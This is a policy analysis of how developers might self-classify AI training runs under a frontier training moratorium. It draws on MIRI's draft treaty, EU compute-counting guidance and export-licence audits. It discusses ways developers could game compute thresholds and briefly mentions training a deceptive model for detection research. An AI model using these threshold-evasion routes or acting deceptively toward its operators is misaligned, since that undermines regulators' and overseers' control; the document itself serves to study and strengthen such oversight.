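# Self-Classification and Voluntary Disclosure in Class-Based Authorization of AI Training

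## Permission by class during a training moratorium

A frontier training moratorium is a legal halt on training artificial intelligence models at or near the limit of current capabilities. During training, a developer feeds data through a model and improves its output by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine that output. Training the largest models occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Moratorium proposals focus on training because once a harmful model exists, someone can copy it, steal it or run it in secret.

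A moratorium could still permit a good deal of training. Hospitals, car makers, universities and hobbyists train models far too small to compete with frontier systems. Banning all of that would sacrifice a great deal and be close to unenforceable on ordinary computers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has already made a similar distinction in a voluntary pause. It moved the start of pretraining (the first and usually largest phase of training) for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 but continued small-scale internal research, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

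Someone then has to decide which side of the line each training run falls on, and the law can arrange this in two ways. An individual licence permits one named activity after an authority has reviewed an application. A class authorization, also called a general authorization, permits in advance every activity that meets published conditions, without individual applications. Export-control agencies have long used both. Their open licences let a firm ship listed goods to listed destinations if the firm itself judges that the shipment qualifies, which is called self-classification. This saves months of waiting and spares the authority from reading thousands of applications for harmless activities, but the authority loses the chance to review an activity before it begins.

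### Tiers in the draft agreements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has published a treaty text that includes both kinds of permission under other names. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describes a coalition that the United States and China would lead and a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), would run. The agreement sorts training by compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

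| Size of the run | Rule | What the CTB receives beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free to proceed | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior report and written approval | All code, all data, an estimate of total FLOP |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, apart from special carve-outs | Depends on the carve-out |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban | Not applicable |

Post-training here means further training of a model after pretraining, and also any training of a model older than the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same numbers.

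MIRI's team acknowledges that compute is a crude proxy for danger. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the team uses it anyway because a developer can estimate compute before a training run starts, whereas nobody can know what a model is capable of until after training. This also makes self-classification possible, since a developer can classify a planned run by its estimated compute without having to certify that the model will be harmless.

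The lowest tier is the simplest form of class authorization, with one published condition and no form to file. Under Article IV, anyone in a member country may carry out a run below 10²² FLOP "without oversight or approval from the CTB". Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach that total, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident. They add that models of that size have so far appeared innocuous.

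Two other articles narrow this freedom. Any cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility, where the CTB may require the operator to declare its workloads and may rerun some of them to check the declarations. Even a small run could therefore have to be declared if it took place in a large data centre. Article VIII restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose systems, with no lower limit on compute. A run of 10²⁰ FLOP that tested such a method would be small enough for Article IV but might still be unlawful, so developers would need to consider a run's purpose as well as its compute.

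The draft switches to individual licensing for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The member state must report the run before it starts and give CTB staff supervised access to the data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be physically present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an approved list. The CTB can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause to one run or a whole class of runs. The draft still grants permission by class for some minor changes to the training procedure, which the CTB approves in advance and the developer can then make without a new decision, provided the CTB is told. These duties formally fall on states, so a developer would meet them through national legislation, which the draft leaves each country to write.

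The carve-outs come closest to a fuller system of class authorization. The CTB may make special provision for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. In the middle tier, it can presume approval for these activities, and above 10²⁴ FLOP it can permit them under supervision. If the CTB published conditions for them and stopped requiring applications, it would create classes based on purpose as well as size. The draft does not go that far, and it does not specify who decides whether a particular run is "medical". Purpose seems harder to check than compute, since a model trained on hospital records may also be useful for many other things.

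The conditions would also change over time. MIRI's team expects the compute needed for a given capability to keep falling, by about a factor of three a year on the estimate it cites. In an emergency, the Director-General could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the coalition's governing council confirmed it. Article III contains no rule for a run already under way when a threshold is lowered, so a developer could begin inside the class and end up outside it without changing anything.

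*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes a similar structure with fewer parts. States would regulate AI systems above a "Danger Threshold" and prohibit those above a higher "Moratorium Threshold". Neither commitment would cover systems below the Danger Threshold. The proposal counts operations in 32-bit arithmetic, while MIRI's draft uses the higher of a 16-bit equivalent and the raw total, so the same training run could have different operation counts under the two texts.

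Restricting hardware is another way to let useful work continue. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of an interdisciplinary research group, describes a "hardwired pause" in which factories would stop making chips suited to training and make chips that can only run approved models. Training-capable hardware might still be allowed in internationally governed "scientific preserves". This scheme would rely much less on anyone's honesty about what a run is for, but replacing the chips that already exist would take years. A moratorium that starts sooner has to depend on rules about use.

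### One run from start to audit

None of these proposals describes a self-classified training run from start to finish. The sequence below combines MIRI's 10²² threshold with routine steps from open export licensing, so it is a projection for AI and includes invented figures.

Suppose a company wants to train a model of 2 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to draft radiology reports. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a little over a third of the limit. The company checks the run's size, purpose and technique against the class conditions in force at the time and concludes that the run qualifies. Depending on the regime, it then either registers with the authority as a user of the class or writes and files a dated record of its reasoning.

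Training takes under three days on sixteen H100s at the speed MIRI's team assumes. The results are disappointing, so the engineers decide to put the same data through the model twice more. This triples the compute to about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, and the run no longer belongs to the class. Nothing on the screen shows the change, so the company stays within the law only if someone recalculates before the extra passes begin and either stops or applies for an individual licence.

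After training, the company keeps as evidence its record of chip-hours, configuration files, code versions, a description of the data and the original classification record. In a post-hoc audit, which may come months later or never, an official compares this evidence with the conditions of the class and, where possible, with independent records such as the data centre's logs. Developers already make a roughly similar judgement under European Union rules, which require them to notify the EU when a general-purpose model crosses a compute threshold, although that duty does not determine whether they may train.

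### Two errors, and who pays for them

Wrongful inclusion occurs when a developer treats a run as part of a permitted class although the run needed an individual licence. The radiology company makes this error if it runs the extra passes without recalculating. The developer gets a better model sooner, while most of the risk falls on the public, if the model proves dangerous, and on competitors who applied for licences and waited. If the model proves harmless, quite possibly nobody will ever learn of the error.

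Under an international agreement, a misclassified run also creates a problem for other governments, which have to guess its purpose. In the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, unauthorised development beyond the Article IV limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Another article lets states respond to credible evidence of such an aim with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military action. The accused state has five days to explain itself, and any forceful measure must be necessary and proportionate. Still, read together, the two clauses could mean that after a company's arithmetic error, its government has to prove that it was not running a secret project.

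Wrongful exclusion is the opposite error, in which a developer applies for an individual licence for a permitted run, or abandons the run. The developer is harmed first, through delay and lost work, and under MIRI's draft it also opens its code and data to foreign inspectors needlessly. Patients or customers who would have used the model lose as well, and reviewers spend time on an unnecessary application. An official can return such an application with a note that no licence is needed, but an abandoned run won't appear in any statistics.

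A developer unsure whether its run will total 0.9 or 1.1 × 10²² FLOP can reduce its risk of one of the two errors only by accepting more risk of the other. Left to its own interests, it will lean towards inclusion, because it keeps the gain while others share the risk. The threat of a penalty counters that tendency, but too heavy a penalty would drive harmless work out of the class. How heavy it should be depends on how much worse one thinks wrongful inclusion is than wrongful exclusion. MIRI believes a single bad run could be fatal, so on its view the penalty should clearly be heavy. Someone who thinks the danger is lower would tolerate more wrongful inclusions for the sake of the medical models.

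### Mistake, carelessness and misuse

Wrongful inclusion can involve very different degrees of fault. An honest mistake is an error made despite reasonable care, as when the radiology company recalculates but its monitoring software under-reports the operations because of a hidden defect. Carelessness is a failure to take the precautions that a reasonable developer would have taken, as when nobody thinks to recalculate. Deliberate misuse is claiming the permission while knowing that the run falls outside the class, perhaps by booking the extra passes as a separate project.

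All three cases involve the same model and the same compute, about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. An auditor who sees only the total cannot tell them apart, which is why the dated record of the company's reasoning matters. An authority can therefore also respond to the run and the developer separately. It may want to stop every such run immediately, whoever was at fault, and decide about punishment later.

MIRI's draft gives more detail on what happens to the run than on what happens to the developer. A state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report it and halt it. The run may resume only with the CTB's approval, so one that crossed the thresholds through a harmless error can still continue if the CTB agrees. But the presumption about superintelligence has no exception for honest mistakes, and nothing in Article IV reduces the consequences for a company that reports itself. For forbidden research,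 by contrast, the draft requires penalties proportionate to the severity of the violation and a secure channel for reporting inadvertent discoveries. It could extend both provisions to training runs without much difficulty.

The distinction matters more as penalties rise. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, US Congress members Sanders and Casar propose up to twenty years in prison for people who attempt to violate or circumvent a pause on advanced AI development, and a "corporate death penalty" for entities that do so. The word "attempt" suggests they mean deliberate conduct, but their summary of the bill does not settle what would happen to a careless company.

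### Adoption as of December 2026

As of 1 December 2026, no adopted law or treaty is known to grant a class authorization for AI training. Binding international rules have generally made little progress. The European Union ratified the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI in May 2026, but the United States has only signed it, China is not eligible to join, and the convention does not provide for monitoring AI research and development, according to OhmyNews' *미국과 중국의 위험한 AI 질주... 빅테크들은 속도조절*.

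Most current proposals in the United States would instead leave training lawful until somebody stops it. Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge suspend a model only if there were an imminent threat of catastrophic harm, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September does not compel them to do anything. Sanders and Casar want a pause, followed by federal approval before deployment, but they name no class of training that could continue in the meantime. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes their bill as unlikely to pass. It had not become law by 30 November, when Casar promoted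 it in reply to a new essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

Amodei's essay contains one exemption by class. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he rejects a full pause and prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, but would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Safety work would be exempt. Unless an agency approved each project, a company would have to judge for itself what counts as safety work.

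China has gone furthest towards sorting models into legal classes, but its draft rules govern transfers of technology abroad and give nobody permission to train. According to The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*, the draft of 16 October 2026 would cover a model if its training took 10²⁶ operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures. Vague conditions make self-classification difficult. The draft does not identify which rankings count, and Chinese companies have already asked the government how to tell whether their models are covered.

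## How a developer classifies a training run, and where errors arise

A developer that wants to rely on a class authorization starts by estimating its run's training compute. The conditions of the class define what counts toward that total, and they may also cover the run's purpose or the finished model's capabilities. The closest existing parallel is the notification duty in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider (the company that places the model on the EU market) must determine for itself whether its model exceeds that threshold.

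Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider estimates its total training compute before it starts the large pretraining run, since that is when it plans and allocates its chips. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks. If not, it monitors its actual and expected compute during the run and for as long as it keeps developing the model. Under a moratorium, a developer would probably follow the same steps, but it would have to stop training when it reached the limit instead of sending a notification.

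### Estimating training compute

The Commission describes two methods, one that starts from the model and one that starts from the chips. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual approximation is the rule of thumb from the radiology example:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

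The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter per token (a multiplication and an addition). In the backward pass, the software works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. Generating text with a finished model involves no backward pass, so it takes about 2 × P × D operations, where D is the number of tokens generated.

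The method that starts from the chips is:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, U is utilization (the average share of that peak the chips reach), and L is the time in seconds. A developer can get N, H and L from its invoices, data sheets and logs. Utilization is harder to determine because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, and before a run the developer can only predict how much.

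The parameter formula ignores operations that grow with the length of the input, an omission that is negligible only if the model is large relative to that length. It can also overstate compute for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. If a model has 200 billion parameters but uses 20 billion per token, entering 200 billion as P overstates the compute about tenfold, and the developer may apply for a licence it does not need. The hardware formula works for any architecture but also counts any other work the chips were doing at the time. A developer can check its total by doing both calculations, which takes little effort. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists agreement between the two methods as one possible way to verify a declared total.

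### A run just inside the limit

Suppose a class permits runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure is hypothetical here, though MIRI's draft treaty bans most training above the same level, and the strict limits in other proposals go as high as 10²⁷, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). A developer plans to train a dense model of 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens:

6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP

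The run is inside the class with 4% to spare. But 1 trillion of the 8 trillion tokens do not exist yet. The developer intends to generate them with a 70-billion-parameter model that it already owns:

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The two figures add up to 1.1 × 10²⁴, which puts the run outside the class. Whether it needs an individual licence depends on whether the class conditions count the making of training data in the total. Only the people who draft the conditions can settle that, because it is a question of what to count rather than how accurately to measure it.

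The developer then tries the hardware formula. It has booked 2,048 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, for 13.7 days, or about 1.18 million seconds. At full speed, the chips would perform 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Utilization | Estimated training compute | Against a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 8.4 × 10²³ | Inside |
| 40% | 9.6 × 10²³ | Inside |
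| 45% | 1.08 × 10²⁴ | Outside |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Outside |

Two competent engineers could expect utilization of 35% and 45%, and so classify the same booking differently. The Commission assumes 50% in its illustrations, which would put this run well over the threshold. The 40% row agrees with the parameter formula, so utilization should be about 40% if the figures for parameters and tokens are right. Measuring utilization during the run would remove most of this error, but too late to inform the decision to start. The EU lets providers choose their method, and a developer under a moratorium would be tempted to choose whichever one put its run under the threshold. An authority could prevent this by requiring both estimates and using the higher one.

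### The EU's tolerance for error

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must document its method, assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. It reports the total to two significant figures in a notification.

For the run above, a reported 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP with a 30% margin could mean anything from about 6.7 × 10²³ to 1.25 × 10²⁴. The EU can tolerate this uncertainty because a model's classification leads to duties rather than a ban, and a provider above the threshold may still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The uncertainty would be a bigger problem for a moratorium with a hard limit of 10²⁴. To be sure of staying within the limit, a developer whose estimate might be 30% too low could plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a quarter less than the law allows. If the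 authority tolerated the error instead, it would have to set the legal limit some way below the level that worried it.

These counting rules do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission follows them when enforcing the Act. No revision of the guidelines is known. In May 2026, the European Commission's official publication page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed the July 2025 text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates the guidelines to April 2026, but it describes the same criterion as the 2025 text, so it is weak evidence of a new version. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 did not change the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital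 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Which compute belongs in the total

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the provider needs the cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The example run would total 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP under the narrow definition and 1.1 × 10²⁴ under the broad one, so the answer to the developer's question depends on which of the EU's definitions applies.

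*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes a stricter default of counting everything a project spends, with only a few exclusions. The main concern is that developers would game a narrower count by leaving out large parts of their work.

| Compute spent on | Commission's cumulative total | *Practical Principles* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
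| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples | Counts |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count if the data already existed as an open resource |
| Failed experiments | Does not count | Counts |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | Does not count | Counts |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Does not count | Counts |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Does not count | Does not count if the only aim is to reduce risks to society |

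The Commission's exclusion for public data looks easy to exploit. Read literally, it would let the developer in the example publish its trillion synthetic tokens and bring its total back down to 9.6 × 10²³ without changing the model. The exclusion exists because nobody can tell synthetic data apart from other public data once they are published. That reason does not apply to a developer that generated the data itself, so a moratorium could count a developer's own synthetic data whether or not it publishes them.

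Failed work raises a similar difficulty. The Commission counts the compute for all 100 samples when a developer generates 100 and keeps the best 10, but it counts none for a failed data-generation experiment whose results the developer discards. A developer that made ten batches and used one could call the other nine failed experiments. Near a limit, that choice could change how the run is classified. If the developer in the example rejected half of its 70-billion-parameter model's output, it would have to generate 2 trillion tokens to keep 1 trillion. This would take 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP and raise the total to 1.24 × 10²⁴.

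Distillation means training a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Suppose training the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP and training the student takes 5 × 10²³. If a class definition counts only the student's compute, the class can include a model whose abilities derive from a run 200 times larger. Counting the teacher's compute as well would exclude nearly every small model distilled from a frontier system, including harmless ones. Clear drafting can show developers which rule applies, but choosing between the rules requires a judgment about risk.

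Even readers with legal training may disagree about which compute to count. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary from Technology's Legal Edge, counts the original model's compute when someone distils it, whereas the Commission's annex lists the training of parent models among the things a provider need not include. The two may be reconcilable, since the Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after pretraining as part of the same model's life, but a developer with a deadline would still have to choose one reading.

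Fine-tuning was once easier to leave out of the compute count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as Erben and colleagues' study, gave three reasons for counting only pretraining. Research on how performance grows with compute had measured pretraining, fine-tuning used little compute by comparison, and so many downstream developers fine-tuned the same model that counting it all was impractical. The paper noted one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pretraining. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the former US Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but fine-tuning probably does count under the AI Act.

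Reinforcement learning makes the omission harder to defend. The model produces many attempts at a task, receives scores for them and adjusts towards the better ones. Generating the attempts can take much of the compute, so 6 × P × D no longer estimates the total well. Under the Commission's general rule, the compute used to generate attempts would seem to count, but not the compute used to train a separate reward model to score them.

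Some in the industry say that parts of this accounting cannot be done. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a comment on the Commission's draft, says that isolating the compute behind the synthetic portions of a dataset is "technically infeasible" and that no standard method exists for measuring training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also says that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute they use. The objection is reasonable for existing datasets but weaker for future runs, because a developer that knows the rule in advance can log each generation job as it happens.

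Erben and colleagues recommend counting compute by default and leaving it out only when it meets clear criteria. Under this rule, a developer that could not separate its records would have to count all of its compute. That would remove most disputes over what counts, but it would also lead to more wrongful exclusions among developers with poor logs.

### Number formats

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers of 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and recent Nvidia chips do 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic but enters the 16-bit peak speed as H may therefore report about half the true number of operations.

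The law can also weight the formats differently. The Commission counts all operations equally, but a rule that converted everything to 16-bit equivalents might treat an 8-bit operation as half an operation. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations would then count as 6 × 10²³. One sentence in the class conditions would remove the ambiguity, and the developer's configuration files would show which format it used.

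### Purpose

Classes such as "safety research" or "medical models" depend on a training run's purpose, which neither formula can measure. A developer might train a model to deceive its operators so that researchers can test ways of catching it. The code, data and compute could be identical if the developer simply wanted a deceptive model. Mixed purposes are more common and just as hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. *Practical Principles* excludes only activities that a developer undertakes solely to reduce risks to society. This settles the mixed cases, but the developer must still judge its own motives.

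The Commission sometimes avoids the problem by looking at the model's abilities instead. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the numerical criterion for a general-purpose model, because it produces text and its training exceeds 10²³ FLOP. The Commission does not regard it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well.

A regulator can also infer intent from documents. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission does this in separate draft guidance on high-risk AI systems from May 2026, where it infers a system's intended purpose from its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a provider advertises a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. An authority could read a training proposal the same way and give no benefit to a "safety" run whose internal plan includes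 a launch date.

Clearer drafting would help, such as replacing "safety research" with a list of permitted experiments, a size limit and a ban on releasing the result. But a list would miss useful research that its drafters had not thought of, and some developers would need to ask the authority in advance. As long as the class depends on motive at all, neither drafting nor measurement will remove the error entirely.

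### Capability, and compute as a stand-in for it

A class might exclude any model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer has to classify the run before the model exists, so it can only forecast the model's abilities from smaller models and earlier results. The Commission already accepts such forecasts as evidence when a provider disputes that its model belongs among the most advanced. A test after training may show that the forecast was wrong, but by then the developer has wrongly included the run in the class and trained the model.

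Better tests would shorten the delay without removing it. Regulators could reduce the problem by permitting the run on condition that the developer tests the model at set intervals and stops if it passes a certain score. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause AI development, objects that capability tests can miss dangers nobody has thought to test for. It would keep compute as the trigger for a pause and use the tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. That division of work also seems sensible for self-classification, because the developer would know the threshold before the run and the authority would have the harder job of setting it.

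Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best available proxy before deployment, but they report that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They point to synthetic data, self-play, and models such as OpenAI's o1, which improve their answers by using more compute when answering. They also admit that AI companies share little about their methods and that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

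The count excludes inference compute, which is the compute a model uses when answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing threshold regimes attach duties to training compute and none to inference, and concludes that a training threshold is useful only as a first screen. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, a little extra training can teach a model to make much better use of inference compute. The paper suggests approximating capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This sum might well predict capability better, but a developer could not confidently use it to classify a run, because the developer does not know in advance how much compute users will spend on each answer.

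A developer could therefore do every calculation correctly and still produce a dangerous model that falls within the class. Even careful self-classification would not catch this error, because the fault is in the class definition.

### Runs that change and rules that age

Later fine-tuning can push a run out of its class, as the radiology company's extra passes did. The Commission treats everything from the start of the large pretraining run as the same model, so any training the provider adds later counts toward the same total. If a moratorium copied this rule, the developer whose run took 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP would have only 4 × 10²² FLOP left for all later training of that model, enough to fine-tune on about 330 billion tokens. A running total with an automatic warning would prevent most accidental crossings if someone were responsible for acting on the warning.

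A hard limit on cumulative compute could also discourage safety work. According to the industry comment on the EU draft, providers near a cumulative threshold might avoid minor safety modifications to stay below it. The incentive would presumably be stronger under a moratorium, where crossing the threshold would be unlawful. Exempting safety fine-tuning would remove this incentive, but it would bring back the problem of classifying runs by their purpose.

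Developers can also combine or divide runs. If a developer trains two models at 6 × 10²³ FLOP each and averages their parameters, the Commission adds the two figures, and the total would exceed a limit of 10²⁴. Splitting a run is harder to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distributed training across reporting boundaries, distillation and fine-tuning among the ways around existing thresholds, and notes that current rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. A clear rule on adding up related runs would help honest developers, but catching dishonest ones would take independent measurement, which the paper finds no jurisdiction has set up.

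Some errors come from using an old version of the rules. In spring 2025 the Commission consulted on a working paper that proposed 10²² FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the texts by the law firm Orrick. The final guidelines in July raised it to 10²³. The Commission explained that several of the smaller models behind the first figure were non-commercial research projects and not typical of what the Act should cover. A company still using the draft would have classified a model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP as general-purpose, although it fell below the final threshold. Dating each version and stating which one governs a run already under way would prevent this kind of error.

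A limit can also go out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably soon exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so it would have to rise with the frontier. A moratorium that aimed to keep models below a fixed level of danger would instead have to lower its limit as better methods extracted more capability from the same compute. Only regular revision can keep a limit current, and each revision leaves another old version that someone might rely on by mistake.

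### Relying on a supplier's classification

Many developers start with a model that another company trained. To classify their own training run, they may need to know how much compute that company used, and often only that company knows.

Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. Suppose the original took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and poses no systemic risk, and the modification takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP. A modifier that knows the original figure is well under its threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier that has to use the fallback has a threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP,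 and its modification uses about fifteen times that. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the original figure, but suppliers may have no duty to provide it. The industry comment pointed out that the EU's draft code of practice expected providers to disclose training compute to the authorities but not to downstream companies, and that the information could be highly sensitive.

A wrong compute figure from a supplier may be worse than no figure. For example, a moratorium might require a developer that modifies a model to count the original model's compute as well as its own. If the supplier states 5 × 10²³ FLOP when the true figure is 8 × 10²³, a developer that adds 3 × 10²³ will believe its total is 8 × 10²³ when it is actually 1.1 × 10²⁴. Every other customer of that supplier starts with the same error. The moratorium's text can specify who is responsible for the error, and the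 itemized accounts that *Practical Principles* recommends would make the supplier's figure easier to check, but neither would ensure that the figure is correct.

*A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, another study in the Joint Research Centre's series, describes a way to depend less on such figures. It considers measuring directly how much a model's capabilities or answers have changed, as well as using indirect signs such as the compute and data used for the change. A developer could compare the original and modified models without seeing the supplier's records, but only after making the modification.

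## What export licence audits find

Nobody knows how often developers would misclassify their runs under a moratorium, because none has had to classify a run for that purpose. Exporters have made similar decisions about goods and technology for decades. The United Kingdom and Japan inspect these exporters and publish summary results, which are the closest available evidence of how self-classification works in practice.

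### How exporters classify goods and choose a licence

Governments publish lists of the goods, software and technology that need an export licence. Many entries cover industrial products with possible military or nuclear uses, such as valves, pumps and pressure gauges, and apply only to versions that meet certain specifications. An exporter compares its product with those specifications, much as a developer would compare a planned training run with a compute limit. The exporter also has to consider who will use the product and what for, since even an unlisted product can need a licence if it may end up in a weapons programme.

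Firms do this checking themselves. In Britain, the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), which runs the licensing system, provides an online tool for finding an item's rating on the control list and any open general licence that might fit. The ECJU's *Compliance code of practice for export licensing* leaves the firm to check its products, destinations and licence options. South Korea has a similar online procedure. According to the trade-security agency's manual, 무역안보관리원's *자가판정 시스템 이용 매뉴얼* (2026), the exporter chooses between goods and technology, searches by keyword, answers questions about the item and registers the resulting certificate.

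*Developments in UK Strategic Export Controls* (2022), a report by the British parliament's Committees on Arms Export Controls, describes three main types of licence. A standard individual licence covers a stated quantity of an item for a named recipient. An open individual licence lets one firm make any number of shipments of specified items to specified destinations, generally for five years, once the government has approved its application. An open general licence is a class authorization, which a firm can use after registering online.

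In 2025, ECJU received 14,849 applications for standard individual export licences, 444 for open individual ones and 1,192 registrations for open general ones. These figures do not show how much trade each type accounts for, because one registration can cover any number of shipments.

In Japan, a firm applies once for a bulk licence and then decides for each shipment whether the licence covers it. Since 2005, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has required applicants for most types of bulk licence to adopt and follow a compliance programme. In fiscal 2024 (April 2024 to March 2025), 1,191 firms had registered such a programme, according to METI's annual inspection report, *外為法法令遵守立入検査の結果について（安全保障貿易管理関係）（2024年度）* (2025).

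### How British inspectors choose firms and grade them

ECJU inspects firms that hold open licences, along with brokers and firms that transfer technology electronically under individual licences. The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of inspection. A first-time check follows a firm's first licence or registration. Routine checks recur at intervals that depend on a risk assessment, or follow a change such as a takeover. A revisit follows a non-compliant result, ideally within six to eight months.

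In 2025, inspectors gave priority to sites that had gone years without a visit and to firms about which they had intelligence, so selection was not random. The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes the same priorities for the year before. Staffing also affects who gets a visit. According to the UK Government's report for 2023, the team of eight inspectors began that year with four vacancies and made 244 checks, compared with 519 in 2021.

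Inspectors work mainly from documents. Licence conditions require a firm to keep records of each export under each licence it uses. *Compliance visits explained*, from the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), says that inspectors compare these records with the terms of the licence and also check for controlled goods that left without one. ECJU's *Changes and further clarification on ECJU's remote compliance checks* says that before a check by video call, the officer tells the firm which exports to have ready, by midday the day before at the latest. This gives the firm time to find its records but little time to fabricate them. ECJU's *Notice to exporters 202004 changes to inspection procedures* (2020) warns that officers can also enter premises at any reasonable hour to inspect records, and that a firm that refuses breaks the law.

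Each firm gets one of four grades. The last column of the table is an inference about what the same grade might mean for AI training.

| Grade | What the inspector found | Possible equivalent for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | All documents in order | A complete and accurate classification record |
| Generally compliant | Minor errors, such as typing mistakes in a licence number | A mistyped class number |
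| Not fully compliant | Repeated minor errors, a substantive error in one of several shipments, or the wrong licence quoted when the firm held another that fitted | A run that claims the wrong class although the developer is registered for the right one |
| Non-compliant | Significant errors, such as goods or destinations outside the licence, or missing permissions | A run above the compute limit, or one without a required approval |

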